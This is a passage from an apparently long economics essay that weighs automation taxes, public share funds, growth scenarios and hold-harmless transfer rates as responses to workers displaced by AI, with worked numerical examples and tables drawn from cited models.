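| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Depends on how the fund gets its assets | Depends on how the fund gets its assets | A share of any payouts |
| Universal basic capital | Taxpayers or donors | Often at birth | Her own shares, if she received any |
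| Universal basic compute | Whoever supplies the computing power | As new models arrive | Computing power to use or sell |

OpenAI's fund would be insurance if the government buys shares for it, a gift if companies donate them, and a tax if the government takes them by law.

A one-time levy would miss the companies that worry Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas most, because nobody has founded them yet. A standing rule could reach them, such as a law requiring every AI company to give the public a fifth of its shares once it is worth $10 billion. Today's workers would then own part of a company founded in 2032, whose shares they cannot buy on any stock exchange today. But founders and their investors would know about the rule from the beginning, and some would choose a different kind of business or another country.

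## The case for slowing or taxing automation when transfers fall short

Transfers and public share funds both leave companies free to automate as fast as they like. Some economists would also slow or tax automation, because they doubt that any realistic payment will make up for what displaced workers lose. Either step would be milder than the outright ban that Chen's households might choose.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

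In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) start from the premise that displaced workers need years to move into a new occupation and can borrow little to live on in the meantime.

Suppose AI cuts our worker's pay from $60,000 to $30,000, and after five years of retraining she finds a job that pays $50,000. She would like to borrow against her future pay, but no bank will lend to her. At a risk aversion of 1, a dollar now is worth 1.67 times as much to her as a dollar in five years.

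Suppose slower automation would raise her pay by $1,000 this year and lower it by $1,300 five years from now. At 2% interest, $1,300 in five years is worth $1,177 today, so someone who can borrow and save freely would refuse this trade. She values the later loss at only $780 today, so she would accept. Companies automate too fast because they set their pace using the market interest rate, which reflects people who can borrow and save freely.

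Beraja and Zorzi prove that in almost any economy of this kind, a government could make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else. It would tax automation to keep wages in the threatened occupation higher in the early years. It would also discourage some displaced workers from moving into safe occupations, which supports wages there and compensates the people who already hold those jobs. The displaced workers give up some later income for more now, as if they had borrowed from workers in safe jobs.

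The argument doesn't depend on valuing equality. Beraja and Zorzi weight people's welfare so that moving money from rich to poor brings no gain, and their planner still taxes automation. The tax is temporary because once workers have moved to new jobs, nobody needs to borrow against a recovery in income.

A government that could give each displaced worker the right amount at the right time would not need a tax on automation. Beraja and Zorzi doubt that any government has the information to do this. A government could instead borrow and send everyone money, but it would have to raise taxes later to repay the debt, and those taxes could push the poorest workers into default.

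### How large the gain is

In their 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimated that the gain from slowing automation was equivalent to a rise of about 4% in everyone's consumption. The published version lowers the estimate to 0.20%. For someone who spends $60,000 a year, this reduces the gain from about $2,400 a year to $120.

The published estimate comes from a model of the American economy since 1980, when 56% of workers had routine jobs. In the model, about a tenth of workers change occupation each year, and their productivity falls by 18% when they do. Workers cannot borrow, but unemployment benefits replace 40% of their pay. Pay in automated occupations ends up about 36% below pay in the others, and half of that gap opens within 15 years.

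The best policy in this model is a tax on investment in automation that starts at 5%, rises to 6.5% over a decade and fades to almost nothing by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Displaced workers gain 0.80%, while workers in safe occupations lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Some people lose because the government here uses only the tax and doesn't also manage how workers move between occupations.

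Among other changes between the two versions, the working paper uses a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, and pay in automated jobs falls faster, by about 35% in 15 years. Beraja and Zorzi report that the gain grows when the wage gap opens faster than it did after 1980. AI could well displace workers faster than industrial robots did, so 0.20% may be too low for AI, at least if displaced workers still have other jobs to move to.

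Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 working paper also tests the tax alongside other help.

| Policy | Gain if the planner has no taste for equality | Gain if the planner adds up everyone's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Automation tax when people have more savings | 0.6% | 2.3% |
| $10,000 for each worker in an automated occupation | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Automation tax and $10,000 | 3.9% | 8.7% |

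The tax adds almost as much when combined with the $10,000 payment as it does alone. Beraja and Zorzi call such a payment generous, but it is less than two months of average earnings in their model and a third of what our worker loses in one year. We can therefore learn little from this result about transfers large enough to replace her pay.

In the row with more savings, people hold liquid savings worth 1.4 years of national output instead of 0.75, and most of the gain from the tax disappears because fewer of them run out of money. This suggests that public loans, which workers would repay from their later wages, might achieve much of what the tax does without slowing automation.

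In the published version, Beraja and Zorzi estimate that helping displaced workers as much as the tax does would take a payment of about $19,000 each, or $1.1 trillion in total, roughly 40 times the long-run cost of the main American program for workers displaced by trade. They conclude that matching the tax with wage supplements could be very expensive. But $1.1 trillion is less than Anthropic's value when it listed, and a government that could tax AI wealth might find it affordable. For our worker, who loses pay worth $374,000 over 20 years, $19,000 would cover about 5% of the loss.

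### Taxing robots to raise low wages

Most economists who favor a robot tax do so to reduce inequality. They have to explain why governments shouldn't tax high incomes instead, since a classic result by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees implies that governments should usually leave machines and other business inputs untaxed.

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) argue in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* that a robot tax can help the government redistribute income, because tax authorities see what people earn but not what they could earn. Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour, or $800 for a 40-hour week, and the government wants to top up her income. Someone who can earn $40 an hour could work 20 hours, also make $800 and collect the same top-up. If a robot tax raises the routine wage to $22 and lowers the higher wage to $38, matching the routine worker's new weekly pay of $880 takes about 23 hours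 instead of 20. Fewer people will be tempted to cut their hours to get the top-up, so the government can afford a larger one.

In their model of the United States, the best robot tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then drops to zero, because by then the workers who chose routine jobs before automation have retired and younger people can train for something else. The government has to announce this schedule and stick to it, although in every later decade it would want to tax robots again to help whoever is in routine work at the time. If young people expected that, fewer of them would avoid routine jobs.

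Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach similarly modest rates by a different method. Their formula, which uses evidence about how robots affect wages, gives a tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. They also show that the best tax may fall even as automation spreads and inequality grows, because the benefit of the tax depends on how much one more robot changes wages, and that effect can shrink. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *When Robots Proliferate Should Protectionism Prevail* suggests that a basic income may then redistribute more effectively.

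Cheap AI makes a robot tax weaker still. In the simplest model that Rebelo and colleagues use, a routine worker earns exactly what the robot that could replace her costs, including tax:

routine wage = (1 + tax rate) × cost of the robot

If a machine can do our worker's job for $30,000 a year, a 5% tax on the machine raises her pay by $1,500. If the machine's cost falls to $1,000, the same tax adds only $50, and it would take a 5,900% tax to bring her pay back to $60,000.

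### A tax system that already favors machines

The case for taxing automation is easier to make if governments now subsidize it. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that the United States taxes labor at 25.5% to 33.5%, and that its tax on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

Suppose a worker would do a job for $50,000 after tax, but taxes raise her cost to the employer to $70,000. A machine can do it for $65,000. The employer buys the machine and saves $5,000, while the government loses $20,000 in revenue. Society has spent $65,000 to replace work that someone would have done for $50,000, so it is $15,000 worse off.

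Acemoglu and colleagues would cut the tax on labor to about 18% and raise the tax on capital to about 27%, which they calculate would increase employment by 4% and welfare by 0.38%. With those rates in place, they see no reason to tax automation separately, as long as problems in the labor market affect all tasks equally. If the rates cannot change, the best substitute is an automation tax high enough that companies automate a task only if doing so cuts its cost by more than about 10%. In the example, the machine cuts the cost by only 7%, so the tax would preserve the worker's job.

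The charge does little harm because it blocks only automation that saves little. A machine that did the same job for $10,000 would replace the worker despite the charge, and by this reasoning it should, because society would save $40,000. The argument is strongest for mediocre AI. If AI soon does most work at a tenth of the human cost, fixing the tax bias will save few jobs, although there will still be no reason to keep subsidizing the machines.

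### Why companies might automate more than is good for them

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that excessive automation can hurt owners as well as workers. Laid-off workers spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on companies other than the one that laid them off.

In a simple example, ten identical companies employ workers who earn $60,000 each. AI can do each job for $18,000, saving $42,000 before the cost of fitting AI into the business. That cost rises steadily from almost nothing for the easiest job to $60,000 for the hardest. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these companies' products. Each layoff therefore costs the ten companies $21,000 in sales, but the company that lays off the worker loses only a tenth of that, or $2,100.

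Each company keeps automating until the next job would cost $39,900 to convert, which is the saving from automating a job minus the sales the company itself loses by doing so. By then it has automated 66.5% of its jobs. If the ten companies could make a binding agreement, they would count the full $21,000 in sales that they lose together for each automated job, and would stop at 35%.

| Share of jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Average income per original worker |
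|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $60,000 |
| 35% | +$3,675 | $45,300 |
| 66.5% | +$698 | $32,070 |

Both sides do better at 35% automation than at 66.5%. Promises to limit automation don't help, because each company earns more by automating further whatever the others do. Adding competitors worsens the problem, since each company then bears a smaller share of the damage. A monopolist would bear all of it, so it would stop at 35% without any agreement.

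A basic income does not change this, because it adds the same amount to a company's sales whether or not the company automates. A proportional tax on profits does not change it either. If the government takes 40% of profits, the company keeps 60% of each saving and bears 60% of each cost, so the same level of automation is still the most profitable. A charge of $18,900 per automated job does work, because it makes the company pay for the sales its rivals lose. The company then stops automating at 35%.

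Payments that go only to displaced workers reduce excess automation in this model. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat them as a rise in the share of lost pay that workers recover. If that share rises from 30% to 65%, each layoff costs the companies only $10,500 in sales. Companies then automate slightly more, about 68% of jobs, but the level that would be best for them together rises to 52.5%, so the excess falls by half. If workers recovered all their lost pay, there would be no excess. The paper's criticism of basic income therefore applies to insurance for displaced workers only if it replaces less than their full lost pay.

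The result depends on total spending falling when workers lose pay. The basic model assumes that owners spend nothing on the companies' products, but relaxing this assumption makes little difference. If owners spent half their profits on those products, the excess in the example would shrink only from 31.5 to 28.6 percentage points. The model also has no central bank to cut interest rates and no investment boom. These omissions matter more, because either a rate cut or a boom could keep spending up while wages fall.

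The companies also always sell the same quantity, so weak demand lowers prices instead of output. Buyers gain from those lower prices, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare by the money incomes of workers and owners. They acknowledge that this understates the gains when AI also makes companies more productive. Leaving out buyers' gains weakens the claim that everybody loses.

Banerjee and Wang (2026) reply in *The Reverse Big Push* that a permanent tax may be unnecessary. They study local service firms, such as law offices, that use AI either alongside a team of specialists or in place of much of the team. Suppose a firm pays the AI supplier 20 cents of each dollar of sales if it has a full team and 40 cents if it doesn't, and the team costs $100,000. The team is worth keeping only if sales exceed $500,000.

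If every firm keeps its team, the staff spend their wages locally and each firm makes $380,000 in profit on $600,000 in sales. If every firm automates, each firm's sales fall to $400,000 and its profit to $240,000. Both situations can last, because no firm gains by switching alone. Banerjee and Wang would charge the automated firms and pay the money to those that keep their teams. Once every firm has its team back, the teams pay for themselves and the payments end. This works only while people improve the service enough to justify their cost.

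Any of these charges would be hard to apply to AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax officials could use payroll and purchasing records to count automated jobs. But a new company that relies on AI from the start has no earlier payroll to compare with and no layoffs to charge for. They also warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggest border charges like those proposed for carbon. The tax alone would not help a bookkeeper whose clients switch to an automated service in another country.

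### What delay costs when growth is explosive

Slowing automation was cheap in Beraja and Zorzi's model because automation brought so little growth. Consumption rose by only 5.3% over 40 years. If the gains arrive in step with automation, the total cost of a slowdown is

lost consumption = full gain × (new half-life − old half-life) ÷ 0.69

where the half-life is the time automation takes to get halfway to its final level. Lengthening it from 16 to 22 years costs their economy about half a year's consumption, spread over many decades. In an economy that AI would eventually make ten times as large, the same slowdown costs 78 years of today's consumption.

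Whether the worker shares in that loss depends on the transfer she would have received. Without a transfer, Chen's large, tenfold singularity halves her consumption, so delaying it by a year saves her $30,000. If his 30% tax funds a transfer, she would have $211,000 after the singularity under his high-waste assumption, so the same delay costs her $151,000.

Delay is also a very wasteful way to help her. For each household that keeps $30,000 because of a year's delay, AI owners give up about $801,000, so 96% of what they give up is lost (the leak in Okun's bucket). Even in Chen's baseline singularity, where output rises by only half, 74% is lost. A tax at the hold-harmless rate would protect her just as well and, with his lower waste parameter, would waste only about 2% of the money in the large case and 10% in the baseline.

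A leak of 96% could still pass Okun's test at a risk aversion of 4, since the owners are few and already much richer than the displaced worker. If no transfer is possible, slowing AI may therefore be better for total welfare than doing nothing. But faster growth makes slowing AI a worse substitute for any transfer that works.

### If AI can do all the work

Slowing automation gives workers time to move to other jobs, but that doesn't help if those jobs are disappearing too. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the reason to slow automation is that displaced workers can't borrow enough against the income they will earn once they move to better jobs. A worker who can never move has no future rise in income to borrow against, so the borrowing limit doesn't affect her. She loses more than a worker who can move, but this reason for slowing automation no longer applies.

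The gap between how much companies automate and how much would be best for them together can also disappear. In the example of the ten companies, if AI were free and fitting it into the hardest job cost less than $39,000, the companies would automate everything even if they acted together.

| Argument | What it needs | If AI can do all work cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers later recover some pay in other jobs | Fails, because pay never recovers |
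| Rebelo and colleagues | Companies still employ some routine workers | The best robot tax is zero |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | AI is barely cheaper than people at some tasks | Fails once AI is much cheaper at every task |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Companies would earn more if all automated less | Fails once full automation earns them the most together |
| Banerjee and Wang | Human teams improve the service enough to pay for themselves | Fails if they no longer do |

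The remaining reason to slow automation is concern for the people who lose from it. A ten-year delay would let a 55-year-old earn full pay until retiring at 65, but a 35-year-old would still face 20 years of losses. A tax on automated work could also raise money for transfers, but this would justify the tax only if it caused less economic waste than other taxes on AI income.

Delay helps the worker most if it gives a government time to pass a transfer that it could not pass later. If a one-year pause made Chen's 30% tax possible, she would keep her $60,000 during the pause and then have $181,000 more each year than she would without the tax.

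## What growth changes in the welfare calculation, and how much growth to expect

Chen expects explosive growth to make even very wasteful transfers work, but his equation for household consumption after the tax supports only part of this claim. Growth can greatly lower the tax that households need to avoid a loss, but it doesn't reduce waste or raise the best tax rate. The calculations behind these conclusions are not in Chen's paper, but they start from his equation and share its assumption that the tax does not shrink the jump in output.

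### What growth leaves unchanged

In Chen's equation, a tax at rate τ wastes a fraction δτ of the revenue, regardless of output. If δ is 0.5, a 30% tax wastes 15% of the revenue whether output rises by half or tenfold.

The best tax rate doesn't depend on growth either. Suppose that, before the singularity, the government places the same value on an extra dollar for the household as on one for the owners. It then responds only to the new gap between them, not to the owners' earlier wealth. It should raise the tax until the waste on the last dollar reaches the most it would accept:

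2δτ = 1 − (household's consumption multiple ÷ owners' consumption multiple)^γ

Each multiple is consumption after the singularity, the tax and the transfer, divided by consumption before all three. The left side is twice the average waste because a higher tax rate also increases the waste on money the government already collects. As in Okun's test, growth cancels out of the ratio. If the household's share halves, the best tax rate at γ = 4 and δ = 0.5 is about 52% at any level of growth.

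| Output after the singularity | Best tax on owners | Household's consumption multiple | Owners' consumption multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 52% | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Half as large again | 52% | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Ten times as large | 52% | 8.6 | 10.3 |

Without growth, the household loses 14% of its consumption even at the best rate. With 50% growth, both groups are better off. Displacement, unlike growth, raises the best rate, to 71% if the household's share falls to a twentieth of its old level. A government that simply added up everyone's welfare would tax even more heavily, because the owners were already richer, but growth would cancel out of its calculation too.

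When γ is above 1, growth reduces the welfare gain from a given tax. For example, suppose output rises tenfold in one economy and 50% in another, with the same displacement in both. At γ = 4, a dollar is worth about 1/2,000 as much to the household in the richer economy. The same tax raises 6.7 times as many dollars there, so the total welfare gain is about 1/300 as large. At γ = 1, the two effects cancel.

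Chen writes that transfers bring "arbitrarily large consumption gains", but he measures those gains from the household's position before the singularity, so most of them come from growth itself.

### The tax that prevents a loss

Growth matters much more if the aim is to leave displaced households no worse off than before. The hold-harmless tax rate follows from setting the household's consumption after the transfer equal to its old consumption. The household must then receive this fraction of the owners' consumption:

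N = α × (1 ÷ (1 + η) − φ) ÷ (1 − φα)

Allowing for waste, the tax rate that delivers it is

τ = (1 − √(1 − 4δN)) ÷ 2δ

In Chen's baseline, N is 18%, and waste raises the necessary tax to 20%.

Chen changes growth and displacement together when he moves from his baseline to his large singularity. Changing them separately shows that they have opposite effects.

| Household's share | Output | Hold-harmless rate, δ = 0.5 | Hold-harmless rate, δ = 0.9 |
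|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | Half as large again | 20% | 23% |
| Halves | Ten times as large | 0% | 0% |
| Falls to a twentieth | Half as large again | 68% | No rate is enough |
| Falls to a twentieth | Ten times as large | 4% | 4% |

In the third row, severe displacement comes with modest growth. With δ at 0.9, waste rises so quickly with the tax that no tax can deliver more than 28% of the owners' consumption to the household. A tax of 56% reaches that limit, but the household ends up with only 65% of its old consumption. Output would have to rise at least 2.3-fold before any tax could prevent a loss.

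The first row is evidence against Chen's claim that deadweight costs make transfers "ineffective in ordinary settings". In his own baseline, a tax of only 20% makes up the household's loss, with a tenth of the revenue wasted. Even with no growth, a tax of 21% would make up the loss if the household's share fell by a tenth. Chen's claim is right only when growth is too small relative to the displacement. At δ = 0.5, if the household's share halves, output has to rise by about 4% before any tax can make up the loss, and if the share falls to a twentieth, output has to rise by about 35%.

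Growth also reduces the share of revenue taken by costs that do not depend on how much the government pays out. Chen's formula leaves these costs out. Suppose a country consumes $30 trillion a year and the office that runs the transfer costs $100 billion a year. If the household's share halves and output rises by half, a 1% tax on owners raises about $290 billion, and the office takes a third of it. If output instead rises tenfold, the same tax raises almost $2 trillion, and the office takes 5%. The office's cost would stay at $100 billion only if officials' pay did not rise with output, or if AI did their work.

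A guarantee of basic needs works in a similar way. Suppose the government promises only that nobody's consumption will fall below $20,000, and the share of output going to a household that used to consume $60,000 falls to a twentieth of what it was. Keeping the promise takes a 13% tax if output rises by half and about 2.4% if it quadruples. If output rises tenfold, the household has $30,000 without any help.

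Growth makes basic needs cheaper to meet, but those needs also make waste harder to justify as people get richer. If a worker has $30,000, an owner has $240,000, and only money above the first $20,000 needed for necessities counts in Okun's test, then at γ = 1 the test allows a leak of up to 95%. Once both are ten times richer, the limit falls to 88%.

Higher prices could offset part of this benefit. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If rents rise along with output, $20,000 will no longer cover a worker's basic needs.

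### When machines can do all the work

How much tax-funded support households need depends on how much growth and displacement AI brings. Since the Industrial Revolution, output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold, and pay has grown with it. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, attributes the rise in pay to the scarcity of labor. People could keep building machines, but they still needed workers to operate them. If machines can replace workers completely, labor is no scarcer than machines, and growth no longer has to raise pay.

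Korinek and Suh (2024) model this idea in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. In their model, all work consists of small tasks, ranked by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a frontier that moves up over time. As long as firms have enough machines for those tasks, people do the rest and earn good wages. If the frontier moves faster than firms can build machines, too many workers compete for the tasks only people can do. Some have to do work that machines also do, and wages fall to what a unit of capital earns.

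In this race, faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them badly. With the model's main parameters, long-run wage growth is 2% a year if 1% of the remaining human tasks disappear each year, 18% if 9% disappear, and only 6% if 15% disappear. If more than 18% disappear each year, wages collapse.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. If automation continues at its traditional pace, output and wages both grow at about 2% a year. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start to rise again around the ninth year, once firms have built enough machines to make human labor scarce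 again.

The early years of a fast transition are the hardest to insure. Suppose that in this model workers own no capital and full automation arrives overnight, before anyone has built more machines. Output rises by 31%, but wages fall by 64% and labor's share of income drops from 66% to 18%. The next table applies Chen's waste formula, with δ = 0.5, to a tax on capital income before depreciation.

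| Capital stock | Output, compared with before | Tax on capital income that restores old wages |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3 times | 54% |
| Four times as large | 4.5 times | 10% |
| Ten times as large | 11 times | 4% |

At 18% growth a year, capital takes about eight years to quadruple and 13 to grow tenfold. So workers may need transfers years before growth makes them cheap. A government could borrow in the meantime, but at a high interest rate, because capital in this model earns 40% a year after depreciation and lenders would want a similar return.

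The amount available to share also grows less than output, because in the long run the fully automated economy invests 56% of what it produces, compared with about 22% at the start. If output rises tenfold, consumption rises only about 5.6-fold. Chen's tax falls on the owners' consumption, so it would raise much less revenue than the growth in output suggests.

In one extension of the model, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, so growth eventually stops and wages still collapse. That would put the economy close to the third row of the hold-harmless table, where the necessary tax is highest. In another extension, AI also speeds up innovation, and workers gain along with the owners of capital. After full automation, a worker earns what a machine earns, so wages return to their old level if machines become 2.8 times as productive.

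Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel reach a similar conclusion about income shares in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. As long as production needs workers, each extra hammer is less useful than the last because there are only so many hands to hold hammers. Saving by the rich therefore raises wages and lowers the return on capital. Once machines can replace workers, extra capital stays useful, and capital's share of income approaches 100%. They note that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

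Ordinary households' share of consumption could fall sharply, judging by the essay's figures on stock ownership. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the remaining 90% own 7%. The other main asset of that 90% is often a house, which Trammell expects to gain little from automation. If consumption came to follow stock ownership, their share would drop from the 70% that Chen assumes to 7%, and output would have to rise tenfold to keep their consumption at its old level. If output only doubled, the hold-harmless tax rate would be 37% at δ = 0.5.

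### Tasks that hold growth back

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that growth might stay slow despite AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarizes their argument: AI could in principle lead to a singularity by replacing people in research, but the sectors hardest to improve still limit growth.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and show how much they matter. If machines do a set of tasks infinitely well, and those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, then

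output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Their main value is 0.3, which means tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

| | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output if software (2% of the economy) becomes free and unlimited | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Output if all cognitive work (a third of the economy) does | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
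| Part of the economy that must become free for output to rise tenfold | 99.5% | 90% | 54% |

In the middle column, free cognitive work raises output by about 50%, as in Chen's baseline. For output to rise tenfold, his larger figure, machines would have to take over almost all work at σ = 0.3. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) identifies checking the machines' work as the last weak link. Even if people had to keep doing 1% of the work for that reason, output could still rise about sevenfold at σ = 0.3.

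The formula also implies that when machines can do a task without limit, its price falls toward zero and the income goes to whoever supplies the tasks that are still scarce. If all cognitive work became free at σ = 0.3, total income would rise by 19%, but the people and firms supplying everything else would earn 78% more. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the share of output going to information technology has stayed below 5% because the price of computing has fallen so fast. A tax on AI owners might then raise little, while electricians and landlords collected most of the gains. Displaced office workers would also look for jobs in the scarce trades, which would hold down wages there.

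Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy where automation produces new ideas and new ideas speed up automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Jones's newer figures raise that growth rate to 13%. In the faster version, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

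In these simulations, capital's share of income depends on whether the last few tasks are automated. If machines eventually do everything, capital takes all the income. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero and growth slows to about 0.5% a year. In the central simulation, the share of tasks left to people shrinks forever but never reaches zero, and capital's share of income stays near its current level. Workers then keep more than 60% of income even while growth explodes. This simulation shows that growth can explode without displacement, whereas Chen assumes that an AI powerful enough to multiply output tenfold would displace far more labor.

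Workers may be better off even when labor's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that AI lowers labor's share but raises wages if it is a moderately good substitute for people, and lowers wages only if it is a very close substitute. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would raise average wages in the United States, though it could lower them in some sectors.

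New kinds of work could limit displacement as well. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share settles at about 60% if new tasks for people appear as fast as automation removes old ones, and at about 40% if none appear. With a 40% share, output has to be 1.5 times as large for workers to earn the same total as with a 60% share.

### What the American figures show so far

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in the data, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for capital. He concluded that a singularity was not near. But he wrote before ChatGPT, and his tests are now more useful as indicators to watch than as a forecast.

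Since then, capital's share has clearly risen. Labor's share of output in American nonfarm businesses fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Nordqvist's *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026) reported the first estimate, 52.9%, as the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. A broader measure is also at a record low. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of all income earned in the country in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

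Productivity gives a weaker signal. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, while labor costs per unit of output fell by 0.7%. These figures imply that hourly pay rose at an annual rate of about 2.9% before inflation, more slowly than productivity. In manufacturing, productivity barely grew. Data from a single quarter are also noisy, and productivity rose by 2.1% over the full year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which is far from explosive growth.

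AI can't have caused most of the long decline in labor's share. On the economy-wide measure in *Resolving the automation paradox*, the share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, before today's AI systems existed. After a fall of that size, output has to be 16% larger for workers to earn as much in total, which takes less than eight years at 2% annual growth. But the individuals who lost their jobs still need insurance, even if workers as a whole gain.

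National figures also can't isolate AI's effect on jobs. Jones compares two occupations to show why that effect may differ so much between jobs. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said we should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and automating it makes the others more valuable. Driving for Uber is closer to a single task, so Jones expects self-driving cars to lower drivers' pay. Our worker's risk depends on how much of her job AI can do, not just on whether it can do the best-known part.

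### How much growth forecasters expect

Forecasts differ enormously. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who put the effect at 0.7 percentage points a year. In *AI in 2040*, staff of the research group Epoch AI forecast growth of 10% a year by 2035, and expect economists to find this absurdly high. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because its author expects automation earlier than Jones does.

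Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as serious constraints. History supports the economists. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the car and the computer (Conversable Economist). But each of those inventions left people plenty of tasks that machines could not do, so this history is weaker evidence about a technology that might take over almost all of them.

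The next table shows what each forecast would mean for the household. The third column gives the largest fall in the household's share that growth alone would offset. The last column gives the hold-harmless tax rate if the share falls by a third, which is the gap between 60% and 40% in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. It again uses α = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, and treats extra productivity as extra output.

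| Forecast | Output compared with no AI | Largest harmless fall in share | Hold-harmless rate if the share falls by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 1.007 times | 0.7% | 62% |
| Aghion and Bunel, over ten years | 1.07 times | 7% | 45% |
| Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, by 2060 | 1.13 times | 12% | 35% |
| Ten years of 10% growth instead of 2% | 2.1 times | 53% | 0% |
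| Ten years of 30% growth instead of 2% | 11 times | 91% | 0% |

The situation behind the 62% figure probably won't happen, because an AI that adds so little to output would also automate few tasks, so labor's share would be unlikely to fall by a third. The second and third rows are more worrying because AI could displace many people without producing the abundance that makes compensation cheap. With growth of 10% or more, the household would need help only if its share fell by more than half. Trammell's figures on stock ownership suggest that the share could fall that far if machines took over nearly all work.

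## How much is lost when the tax falls on AI income instead of wages

The hold-harmless tax rates all depend on how much revenue the tax wastes. Chen assumes a single value for this waste, δ, whatever the government taxes. In practice, waste varies by tax, and AI would move income from work to capital, changing which taxes can raise much money. Waste could then fall or rise, depending on whether the government taxes what owners spend, the rents they earn, or the normal return they need in order to invest.

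### Why wage taxes would raise less

Rich countries get most of their revenue from work. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a wage tax could raise in their model, where a is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls:

largest possible revenue ÷ output = (1 − a) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − a))

The next table uses ε = 0.5, which means that people work about 5% less if they keep 10% less of their pay.

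| Capital's share of income | Wage tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 50% |
| Half | 80% | 40% |
| Three quarters | 89% | 22% |
| Nine tenths | 95% | 9.5% |

American governments collect about 25% of output in taxes of all kinds. By this formula, no wage tax could raise that much once capital's share passed 71%. The true ceiling is probably lower, because the formula assumes that companies keep the same amount of capital when people work less.

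If output grew tenfold, 9.5% of it would nearly equal the country's entire output today. But to raise that much from wages, the government would have to take 95% of the pay of people who still had jobs, and they are not the main winners from AI.

### Taxing what owners spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes instead. Suppose an AI owner has $1 million and the government adds a 25% tax to everything people buy. Her money now buys goods worth $800,000 before tax, a fifth less than it did. If she invests the money and doubles it, her $2 million buys $1.6 million of goods, again a fifth less. Since she loses the same share whenever she spends, the tax gives her no reason to save less.

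A tax on investment returns gives a saver a reason to spend sooner, because the tax takes a larger share of her money the longer she waits. If her money earns 5% a year and the government takes 40% of that, she keeps 3%. After ten years she has 17% less than she would have had without the tax, and after 30 years 44% less.

Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth, both at the rate

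equivalent rate = consumption tax ÷ (1 + consumption tax)

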